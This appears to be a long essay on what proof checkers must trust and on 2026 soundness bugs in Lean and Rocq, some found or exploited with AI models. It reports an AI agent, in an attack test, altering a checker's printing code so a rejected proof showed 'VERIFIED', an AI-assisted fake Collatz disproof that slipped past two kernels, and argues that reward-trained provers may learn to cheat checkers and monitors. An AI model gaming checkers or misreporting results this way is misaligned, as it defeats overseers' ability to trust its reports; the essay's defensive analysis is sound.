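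A fault in the kernel lets an invalid step through, and one such step can be enough to prove anything. Developers reduce this risk by keeping the kernel small, testing it, writing a second kernel to compare it with, and proving the code correct.

The parser turns a file's text into the kernel's internal form, and the printer turns that form back into text. If the parser misreads a statement, the kernel checks the wrong statement, even though the kernel itself works correctly. If the printer is faulty, a reader may see a theorem that the kernel never accepted. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagines a dishonest contractor who conceals a bad verification by tampering with how formulas are parsed and displayed.

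Philipp's AI-built checkers had problems both in how their input parsing was tested and in how they reported results. A reviewer planted 18 errors in one parser, and the agents' own tests missed 15 of them. Three of those could have led to false acceptances, for example by swapping "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which caught all 18. A version of one checker passed formal verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the verification had covered the checking but not the code that printed the result.

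A compiler fault can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code. Philipp's system has two checkers for most kinds of certificate, built with different compilers, so one compiler fault should affect only one of them. A verified compiler gives a stronger guarantee. The SAT proof checker cake_lpr was built with one, CakeML, so its correctness proof extends to its machine code. Philipp's fast checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler, and ran about eight times faster in Philipp's tests.

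The operating system loads the checker and supplies its files. A fault in the operating system could give the checker the wrong file or let another program overwrite its memory. Even a sound operating system can pass on harmful settings. During an attack test, an AI agent altered the printing code of one of Philipp's checkers so that a setting in the operating system could replace the verdict. With that setting on, the checker printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, although its numeric return code still signalled failure. Philipp's checkers now start without such settings. Rerunning the check on an isolated machine with a different operating system would also help.

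A proof checker ultimately depends on the processor and memory of the machine that runs it. Paulson recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that Intel's 1994 Pentium chip made detectable errors in floating-point division. Proof checkers do little floating-point arithmetic, so this fault probably would not have affected them, but a fault in comparing whole numbers could. A random memory error is more likely to crash the checker or spoil a valid proof than to make an invalid one pass. Repeating the run on another machine guards against random errors, but chips of the same model share design faults, so the second machine should have a different kind of processor.

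### Storing the proof or guarding the theorem

Designers of proof assistants have two classic ways of keeping most of their software out of the trusted base. One is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created the early proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s. It works as follows:

1. The user writes a script, and the proof assistant's tactics search for a proof.
2. The tactics produce a complete list of low-level steps, known as a proof object.
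3. The assistant stores the proof object with the statement.
4. A small, separate program reads both and checks that every step obeys a rule.

Paulson quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who say that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "independent checking by a small program". A doubter can write that program. They then have to trust the program, the logic, and the compiler and machine they chose, but not anything that happened in the first three steps.

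Robin Milner developed the other design because proof objects take up so much space. His first prover, Stanford LCF, ran in 1972 on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. The design relies on types, which are labels that a programming language attaches to data. A strictly typed language refuses to run a program that uses data of the wrong type. A prover of this kind for the four clauses would work as follows:

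1. The kernel defines a type called "theorem" and hides the means of creating values of that type.
2. It offers other code just two ways to obtain a theorem. They can ask for one of the four clauses, or give the kernel two existing theorems to resolve.
3. A tactic asks for clauses 1 and 2 and has the kernel resolve them, which gives the theorem x. It obtains "not x" from clauses 3 and 4, and the empty clause from these two results.
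4. If a tactic tries to label the empty clause a theorem without going through the kernel, the language rejects the tactic.

The computer can now forget lines 5 and 6. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest. The preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, quoted by Paulson (2012) in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, says that "all values of type thm must be theorems", however complex the user's procedures are. HOL Light and Isabelle still use this design. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, describes it as the foundation of everything in Isabelle/HOL.

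The LCF design normally leaves no certificate. Anyone who doubts a proof has to run the script again in the same proof assistant or have the assistant record its steps, which some can do on request. The design also adds the type system of the assistant's implementation language to the trusted base, because a program that could relabel other data as a theorem could forge one.

De Bruijn's design avoids both problems, but its checker may not stay small. Paulson says some advocates of the design treat failing to store proofs as almost shameful, while Rocq users have many tricks for shrinking their own proof objects. A common one, which Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem, is to have the checker run a calculation so that the proof doesn't have to store every step. The checker must then be able to do that calculation, which can make it larger.

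### How much belongs in the kernel

A small checker is useful to someone who doubts a proof only if the checker is easier to examine than the proofs it checks. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, a co-creator of the prover NQTHM, that the prover's code used to be longer than all the proofs it had checked. Anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the code. The proofs became longer than the code only when Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

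Kernels in use today differ greatly in size, although line counts depend on what one includes:

| Proof assistant | Approximate kernel size | What the kernel contains |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 400 to 500 lines of OCaml | ten basic rules, three axioms, and rules for defining new constants and types |
| Lean 4 | thousands of lines of C++ | inductive types, quotients, evaluation of functions, and fast arithmetic on large numbers |
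| Rocq | tens of thousands of lines of OCaml | inductive and coinductive types, termination checks, modules, and fast evaluators |

Rocq and Lean use dependent type theories, in which a type can mention particular values, such as "list of length 5". Paulson thinks these systems put too much in the kernel, as the title of his Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* suggests. One example is inductive types, which specify how to build their members. For instance, every list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. Paulson's history *50 years of proof assistants* describes how researchers added such definitions to an earlier theory, the calculus of constructions, to obtain the calculus of inductive constructions. Rocq and Lean both use versions of this later theory.

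In HOL Light, code outside the kernel builds lists from simpler objects and proves the usual facts about them with the ten basic rules. If that code is wrong, the construction fails, but no false theorem results. Lean's kernel itself must check whether an inductive definition is legitimate and work out the rules for reasoning about it, so a mistake there can be a soundness bug. A mistake of this kind prompted Paulson's post. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it concerned nested inductive types, such as trees that keep their branches in a list. Paulson says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

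Carneiro's account of Lean partly supports Paulson. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's because reports of faults in Rocq kept appearing, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's release history. The developers of Lean 4 then added large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and other features to improve performance, which introduced some soundness bugs. But the demand for speed seems to have been as much to blame as the type theory. Dependent types don't require built-in arithmetic on large numbers, and someone could add the same shortcut to an LCF-style kernel.

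### Thompson's compiler

People who read a kernel's source code learn what the kernel does only if the compiler translated it faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued in 1984 that reading the compiler's source code as well doesn't settle this. His argument describes an attack:

1. An attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this alteration.
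2. The attacker adds another alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and then deletes both alterations from it.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the compiled program that everyone uses still contains the alterations and copies them into each new version of itself. The same attack would work on a proof assistant if the compiler recognized the kernel's source and altered the compiled kernel to accept a particular false theorem. Someone who read the source of both the kernel and the compiler would find nothing wrong.

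David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler T to test the suspect compiler A, whose published source code is S.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, contains different machine code from A, but it should behave as S prescribes.
2. Compile S with B.
3. Compile S with A.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3 bit by bit.

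If A has not been tampered with, A and B both carry out the instructions in S, so they produce identical output from identical input. If A contains Thompson's alterations, its output contains them too, but the output of step 2 does not unless T inserts the same alterations. T can therefore be slow, or even contain a different attack, as long as it translates S correctly.

A match shows that A corresponds to S, but S may still contain mistakes or visible sabotage. The method also needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. These conditions are modest, and meeting them makes reading the source worthwhile again. Wheeler's method forces an attacker to corrupt two unrelated compilers in matching ways, though it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

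### Checkers with correctness proofs

Some researchers have proved that a checker is correct. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can use a proof assistant to prove its own full logic sound without assuming something more. The projects below deal with this limit in different ways.

In 2006, John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used HOL Light itself to verify a detailed model of its kernel. In one version of the proof, the logic under study lacked the axiom that an infinite set exists, and he proved this weaker logic consistent in full HOL Light. In the other, he kept that axiom but added an assumption about larger sets to the system he used for the proof. His model left out the rules for making new definitions. Because he verified a model and not the OCaml program itself, a fault in the program or in OCaml's compiler could still have gone unnoticed.

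Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its developers proved that every theorem the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic, so readers don't have to trust the source code or the compiler separately. The proof assumes that a large enough collection of sets exists, that the formal description of the processor is accurate, and that the operating system loads the program and passes its data correctly. Readers also need to trust HOL4, the related proof assistant that checked the proof.

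In Rocq and Lean, a proof of a theorem is an expression whose type is that theorem, so checking a proof means checking a type. The MetaRocq project wrote a formal description of Rocq's core logic and a type checker for it, both in Rocq. The team proved that the checker accepts exactly the expressions that the rules allow. They assumed that calculations on well-typed expressions always end. Rocq can't prove this about its own logic, because it would imply that the logic is consistent. They also assumed some properties of the test that recursive functions finish, and left out some features, such as modules. The verified checker is an alternative to Rocq's ordinary kernel, which remains unverified.

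Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a similar project for Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. Carneiro couldn't assume that Lean's calculations always end, because work by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel provides an example of one that doesn't. Lean4Lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain kinds, a limit that no proof in Mathlib exceeds.

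Carneiro has proved the main body of the type checker correct. For example, any two expressions that the comparison function reports as equal are equal under the formal rules. But the proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, the part of Lean's kernel that caused the trouble described above. It also relies on the conjecture that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro published a proof of this conjecture but later reported an error in it. The verification also doesn't cover the function that adds new theorems to the library, so it currently applies only to a checker working with a fixed library. The kernel can't be used without this function.

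One remaining assumption is false. Lean stores a certain number about each expression in a 20-bit field, and Carneiro's proof assumes that the field always holds the correct value, although the value can be too large to fit. Lean crashes before such an expression can do harm, but Lean's logic does not model the crash, so the assumption contradicts what Lean can prove. Taken literally, the correctness theorem therefore guarantees nothing. In practice, the work is still good evidence about the functions Carneiro examined. The attempt to prove them correct had already exposed a soundness bug, which the Lean developers fixed.

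### A list of what is still trusted

Claims that a checker is "verified" often leave readers to work out what the verification assumed. Philipp's system attaches a trust manifest to each result, listing what remains trusted. The manifest also gives the size of the trusted code written for the system, not counting blank lines:

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
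| Copies of the specifications for the fast checkers | 2,538 |
| Parsers and related code in Standard ML | 5,649 |
| One unverified parser in Rust | 1,659 |
| Rust code for input and output | 1,150 |
| Tools that stop agents from breaking the rules | 1,357 |

This comes to about 15,000 lines. The AI agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust, so most of their work is outside the trusted base. For LRAT certificates, the Isabelle specification that a human has to understand is only 26 lines.

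The manifest also includes software that Philipp's agents didn't write. The slower checkers depend on Isabelle's kernel, the program that runs it, its code generator and a Standard ML compiler. The fast checkers depend on the Rust compiler and library, and on parts of Verus, the program that verified them. A separate run certified 95.9% of the proof obligations in Verus's own library of proved facts. The other 87 were checked only by z3, a large solver that the project was meant to avoid trusting. Philipp doesn't consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that built the software.

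The manifest has other weaknesses. No human has read the parsers it lists. The tools that protect it run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could in principle change both a protected file and the entry meant to reveal the change. Listed components can also have known faults, such as the three bugs in the version of Verus that Philipp used, which let false claims pass. Philipp argues that these bugs don't undermine the results, because every accepted certificate has also passed a checker that doesn't run Verus. Without the manifest, an outsider would find it hard to ask about these weaknesses.

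### Who checks the checker?

Each remedy so far brings in something else to trust. HOL4 checked Candle's correctness proof, so one can ask who checked HOL4. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use this regress to renew the attack on formal verification that they began with Perlis in 1979. The paper responds to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of which they say Lean had verified. They argue that a mathematician who accepts those 162 must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the Lean compiler and the programmers who wrote the kernel. They cite Thompson to show that the chain continues through the C++ compiler and the operating system. They conclude that the proof is only a "dogmatic assertion" unless people can trace and verify every link.

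The AI model's reasoning doesn't belong in this chain, because the checker doesn't use it. The translation matters because it might produce the wrong statement, but a person can compare that statement with the original problem without trusting the translator. DeMillo and Lipton are right to include the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They are also right to object to the Lean website's promise of "absolute correctness", which no trusted base could justify.

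Their standard is too strict, though. Mathematicians who rely on one another's published proofs don't trace every link either, so by this standard the social process that DeMillo and Lipton defend would produce dogma too.

They make a better point about the concentration of risk. A faulty kernel may let through bad proofs anywhere in a library, and later proofs may depend on them, whereas a careless referee lets through one bad paper. This danger, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse", is a good reason to examine a kernel much more carefully than any single proof. The extra effort is reasonable because the same kernel checks so many proofs.

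The usual reply to the regress is that it ends in parts that are small, public and tested in other ways. HOL Light's kernel fits this description well, since a competent programmer can read its few hundred lines of OCaml, and many have. A modern processor, however, is neither small nor open to public inspection. People trust processors mainly because they use them constantly for other work, where most faults would show up, and because they can repeat a check on a different chip. Compiler source code is often public but far too long for one person to read, so trust in compilers has to rest mostly on testing and Wheeler's method.

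In Philipp's system, Verus used z3 to verify the fast checkers, which then certified z3's answers. That alone would be circular, so Philipp also requires a checker with a correctness proof in Isabelle to accept the same answers. The Isabelle proof doesn't depend on z3.

Multiple checks support a result only to the extent that they differ from one another. Lean4Lean and the original Lean kernel share the code that represents expressions, so a bug in that code could affect both. Nearly all of Philipp's agents use the same AI model, and Philipp acknowledges that they may make the same mistakes in specifications and parsers.

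A reader can sometimes check a proof without relying on any kernel, compiler or machine. Paulson wants people to write proof scripts clear enough to read, partly because sceptical mathematicians want assurance that doesn't depend on computers. Anyone can work through the three-line refutation with a pencil. The manager with several million clauses can't do either, so people have to rely on some kernel, compiler and machine for that result, though they can choose which ones.

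## Errors found in checkers, and what a second checker adds

How much to trust a kernel depends partly on how often kernels have been wrong. Until 2026, people found most of the known soundness bugs, usually a few at a time. AI models now find such bugs much faster, and some of the people running the models are looking for them on purpose.

People who find a soundness bug usually demonstrate it by proving False, the name in Lean and Rocq for a statement that can never be true. False corresponds to the empty clause in the refutation of the four clauses.

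### Isabelle and Rocq

Paulson counts soundness bugs in Isabelle in 2005, 2015 and 2025, or about one a decade. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an example of Isabelle accepting circular definitions, where a constant depended on a type and the type depended on the constant. Each step of the resulting proof obeyed the rules of inference, but the definitions contradicted each other. Despite the low count, Paulson writes in Machine Logic that, for all he knows, somebody will find a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

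Rocq's developers keep a much longer public list of critical bugs. Debian's copy, *critical-bugs.md*, sorts them by the part of the system they affect. Many are in two checks that Rocq needs because of its type theory. The termination check makes sure that recursive functions finish. Proofs in Rocq are functions, so a proof that called itself forever could "prove" any claim by assuming it. The universe check stops a type from containing itself, because that would allow a version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

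A developer says in *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a forum thread from before Coq became Rocq, that a serious change to the kernel's theory traditionally needs a peer-reviewed paper to justify it. The developer still calls the module system "fuzzy" and another feature "outright broken", and says the team has started to record soundness bugs the way other projects record security holes.

In 2026 a researcher using the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Security advisories now cover such flaws. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a flaw in the termination check that affects every version before 9.2.0, and credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding it. Version 9.2.0 can still leave the universe check off when it should be on, according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised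 After Module Close*, and another VulnCheck advisory reports a further termination flaw in that version. VulnCheck rates all three flaws as medium severity.

Ranking the two systems by these counts would be a mistake. Rocq's kernel is far larger than Isabelle's and has more code that could contain bugs, which supports Paulson's complaint about large kernels. But the length of a public bug list also depends on how hard people have searched and how openly the developers report what they find. Nobody knows how many bugs a comparable search of Isabelle would find.

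### Lean's bugs in the summer of 2026

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in about a month. Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. The next came from the Collatz case, described below. The reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel since July, five of which fixed definite soundness bugs, including these two. Its *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* lists three more soundness fixes.

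The table refers to nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and to Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from people or programs that may be cheating.

| Fixed | Kind of flaw | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | missing check on one kind of definition | Comparator users unaffected |
| 28 July | missing check on nested inductive types | nanoda did not share the flaw |
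| 10 August | fault in the module system | Comparator users unaffected |
| 10 August | failure to recognize some types as propositions | nanoda did not share the flaw |
| 10 August | clash between users' names and the kernel's own | Comparator users unaffected |
| 21 August | cached comparisons that depended on the order of earlier ones | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August | faulty test for whether something is a proposition | lean4lean probably unaffected, but nanoda accepted the false proof |
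| 21 August | memory corruption | nanoda did not share the flaw |

The flaw in cached comparisons meant that the kernel could return different results for the same comparison depending on what it had compared before. This is close to the faulty lookup that would undermine transparency in Duede and Davey's sense. The August release also stopped using old versions of the library that Lean relies on for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

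Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three bugs with the company's internal models and reported them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists the same three bugs again, along with several new defensive checks. It says that triggering any of the three requires a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to people who only use Lean to check their own work.

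A false proof can also pass the checker without a fault in the kernel. Lean users can have a compiled program do a long calculation and tell the kernel to accept its answer as an axiom. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported an operation whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this disagreement to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean marks the proof with blue ticks as accepted, and only the list of axioms it depends on reveals the problem.

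### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Mathematicians have failed to prove it for nearly a century, and extensive testing has found no exception.

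On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of a conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a roughly week-old version of nanoda accepted it. The two kernels were written separately, so anyone who trusted their agreement had reason to think the conjecture was false.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. A surprising theorem about numbers might have been true, but False can't be, so the kernel had to be at fault.

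According to de Moura's postmortem, the proof got past both kernels because each had a different flaw. Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain nested inductive types. Nanoda checked that part but mishandled another kind of expression. The part of the proof that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's flaw, and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

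It is unclear how the AI model came to combine the two flaws. The nanoda report had appeared shortly before, which Kumar thinks was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen it. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models strong enough to make them had recently become available.

Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report and released new versions after Breitner's review. They classed the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that a dishonest proof could exploit the bug even when the reader used Comparator. It recommends the latest nanoda to anyone who has to deal with such proofs, and says the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, will invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

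The bug was difficult to trigger by accident. Lean normally checks a definition before passing it to the kernel, and that check would have caught the error. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and Kumar's proof used one to pass a definition straight to the kernel. The kernel is supposed to reject any invalid definition it receives, so it should have caught the error without the earlier check.

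Kumar did not intend to deceive mathematicians for long. According to one author of *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he cheekily used the fake disproof to help launch his company, which uses Candle, the version of HOL Light with verified machine code. He helped create Candle. The same author says that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including the AI model Claude, could find the cheat.

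### Accidents and searches

The Collatz proof was very different from the mistakes that proof checkers were built to catch. An engineer who forgets a case may hit a soundness bug by chance. A program that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts will find such a bug much more often, even if nobody designed it to exploit bugs.

The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if it aims to produce a valid proof, and malicious if it deliberately tries to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It treats AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a sensible way to decide how carefully to check, even if it seems unfair to an AI system that has never cheated. Companies train such systems by rewarding them for proofs that a checker accepts. An invalid proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a valid one, so the training does not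 favor valid proofs over these invalid ones.

There is little evidence that this already happens. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited quirks of Lean so far. One of the LessWrong post's authors suspects that OpenAI's models may have found some of the summer's bugs while trying to earn rewards, but says this is unclear. Lean's release notes attribute those finds to adversarial testing, meaning that people set the models to look for bugs. Either way, the summer's finds show that the models can find such bugs.

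To see why the difference matters, suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the Collatz conjecture is false. If it is false, an AI system's search has a chance r of producing a real disproof. If it is true, the search has a chance f of finding a flaw in the checker and producing a fake one. For simplicity, we can ignore fake disproofs of a conjecture that really is false. By Bayes's rule, once the checker has accepted a disproof, the chance that the conjecture is false is

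0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95f).

If r and f are both 1 in 1,000, the answer is still 5%, because an accepted disproof was equally likely either way. If r is 1 in 1,000 but f is 1 in a million, the answer rises to about 98%.

So a checker can be reliable by ordinary standards and still be useless for a sensational result. Its value depends on how hard it is to find a flaw in the checker compared with finding a real proof. Suppose a routine lemma has an even chance of being true, and the system has a 90% chance of proving it if it is. Even with f at 1 in 1,000, acceptance raises the lemma's probability to 99.9%. But nobody has settled the Collatz conjecture in nearly a century, so r is tiny, and f has to be far smaller still for acceptance to be convincing.

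More computing power doesn't necessarily help, because each extra attempt at a proof is another chance to trigger a flaw in the checker. If each of a million independent attempts has a one in a million chance of triggering a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something will eventually get an acceptance, even if no real proof exists.

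Paulson has pointed out that the known soundness bugs have had little practical effect, which is a good reason not to panic about honestly produced results. Most of the bugs appear only with odd input that nobody would write by accident. Developers also rebuild the large libraries whenever the proof assistant changes, and a proof that depended on a bug should fail once the bug is fixed. Nanoda, which lacked most of the flaws in the table, accepts all of Mathlib.

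Paulson's point is weaker as a prediction, because nearly all of the experience behind it comes from people who wanted valid proofs and had little to gain from fake ones. The bugs had little effect partly because nobody was trying to exploit them. An overseer can therefore rely on Paulson's observation when a colleague wrote the proof, but much less when the proof comes from a system that was rewarded when the checker accepted its proofs.

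### Comparator

A Lean file from an untrusted source can cause trouble before the kernel sees any proof. Because such a file can run programs, it can change what familiar notation means or tamper with other files on the reader's computer. Comparator is meant to deal with both dangers. Lean's *Comparator* sets out how it works:

1. The reader writes a trusted file containing the theorem to be proved, and leaves the proof blank.
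2. Comparator builds the submitted file inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to keep the file's programs away from the rest of the computer. It then exports the results as plain data.
3. It compares the submitted theorem with the reader's, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms the reader has allowed.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the reader has asked for this, through nanoda as well.

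The export step produces plain data, which can't run anything. A program written to cheat may tamper with the kernel's memory while the file is being built, but it can't tamper with the fresh copy of the kernel that receives the data. This is why three of the summer's bugs didn't affect Comparator's users.

Comparator still requires that the reader's own file and everything it imports be trustworthy, and that the sandbox work. The reader must not have compiled the submitted file earlier on the same machine, because it could have altered the trusted file then. Lean's kernel must also be correct, but with nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

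The Lean FRO built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems solve mathematical problems, and Rute thought in December 2025 that it was in beta at best. The Lean Language Reference now calls Comparator combined with external checkers the gold standard, and says that this protects readers against a bug unless all the checkers have it. That claim doesn't cover the Collatz proof, which passed both kernels because each had a bug that the other lacked.

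### What a second checker adds

If accidental errors are the only concern, the value of a second checker depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose each wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs. If their failures are independent, both will accept an invalid proof 1 time in 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from flaws that the two share. The shared flaws alone let through 1 invalid proof in 10,000, and the rest add less than one in a million:

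1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1/10,000.

The second checker is still worth having because it cuts the errors by a factor of ten, but we would expect a factor of a thousand if the two checkers failed independently. A third checker with the same flaws would make almost no difference. Replacing one of the first two with a checker that doesn't have those flaws would help more.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

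The programs were quite reliable. Six of them never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made mistakes in the same places.

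Even so, most failures in the experiment affected only one program, so comparing two programs would have exposed most of them. A second program is therefore still useful, although the result counts against multiplying the error rates together. The figures come from students' programs for a single task, so we should not expect them to carry over to proof checkers.

Writers of different proof checkers can make the same mistakes because they all have to implement the same difficult type theory, and some of them copy from existing checkers. Lean4Lean had the same bug in nested inductive types as Lean's official kernel because Carneiro had carried that part over from the kernel. Writers may also misunderstand the rules in the same way, especially when nobody has written the rules down completely.

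The summer's bugs give a rough idea of how often Lean's kernel and nanoda share flaws. Lean's release notes cover nanoda's behavior for five of the eight bugs, and nanoda shared one of those five. If a fifth of all wrong acceptances came from shared flaws, the two kernels in the example would both accept 1 invalid proof in 5,000. But five bugs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people who search for flaws with AI models may find different kinds from those that honest users run into.

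### When the producer chooses the input

All these figures are based on the assumption that the invalid proof was written without regard to the checkers' flaws. Someone searching for flaws can look for one in each checker and then write a single proof that uses both, as in the Collatz case. If finding a flaw in one kernel takes a month, finding one in each may take about two. A second kernel might reduce accidental errors a thousandfold, but it only doubles the time needed for a deliberate search. It could give more protection if the flaws are hard or impossible to combine.

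An overseer can gain an advantage by requiring a producer to submit a certificate before the producer knows which checkers will examine it. The producer then has to prepare for all of them, including versions that haven't been released yet. The Collatz proof, for example, passed one version of nanoda but would have failed the following week's version. This works only if the overseer has the certificate itself and not just a record of the check.

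De Moura similarly thinks that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the fake proof needed two distinct bugs, but he adds that users need current versions of both kernels. That seems right, though a current version protects only against flaws that somebody has already reported.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, lets people compare checkers by running them all on the same tests. Anyone can write a kernel and submit it. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers said this is useful because a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. When two kernels disagree, at least one is wrong, and people can find out which without having suspected either.

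The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid proofs, which they should accept, and invalid ones, which they should reject. Its *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 148 of 150 valid ones. It failed to process the other two, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. It checked Mathlib in 16 minutes, so running time is no longer a good reason to leave out a second kernel.

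Another 30 tests have no expected answer, so if one kernel accepts and another rejects, the site counts neither as wrong. These tests cover cases where Lean's rules are unsettled. Two kernels that pass every other test could therefore disagree about a proof that uses such a rule.

After developers fix a bug, the false proof that exposed it can be used to test other checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* uses a false proof based on the bug in cached comparisons. Of 18 programs, 12 rejected it, including nanoda, Lean4Lean and the repaired official kernel. An older official kernel accepted it, as did two kernels by other authors and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file. One program crashed and another declined to give a verdict.

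The kernels are less varied than their number suggests. Several have names that suggest they are related to nanoda, so they may share its flaws. A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests for false proofs are based largely on known mistakes. Nanoda's score doesn't rule out another flaw like the one it shared with Lean's kernel in August.

### A bet on human review

If a false proof passes both Comparator and a second kernel, people may still notice that something is wrong. Max and Thomas, who signed the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on how well this will work. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw in it. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

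Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI systems to exploit them. Max, who has worked in computer security, argues that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on Lean proofs, and that systems trained this way regularly learn to cheat. A system that learned to get past the kernel and the company's own monitors would also have learned to fool people.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, thinks reviewers will probably catch fake proofs, because these tend to be brittle and to look strange in at least one way. When someone wrote out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel. Reviewers can write programs that repeat this test on every definition in a file and list the ones that fail. This is safe because the exported data can't attack their computers.

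Thomas's case is convincing for a short proof that has attracted attention. He admits that a small exploit inside an enormous proof would be completely different, since an AI system can easily produce a hundred million lines of code. Trail of Bits says Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem is 13 million lines long. The bet also requires at least two experienced programmers to look at the proof, but probably no experienced programmer will ever look at a certificate about a company's payroll server.

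## Whether the certified statement is the intended one

Even a kernel without bugs establishes only the statement it is given. Comparator, for example, checks that a submitted proof establishes the theorem in the reader's own file, but that doesn't help if the reader wrote down the wrong theorem. Fidelity is the match between the formal statement a checker accepted and the claim people take it to express. The engineer who left the guard out of the fourth requirement had a valid refutation, but of a formal statement with poor fidelity. Pollack left it to a human reader to judge fidelity, and in 1997 a person had normally written the formal statement too. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing hundreds of formal statements, often with no record that a person had read them.

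### Ordinary ways to get a statement wrong

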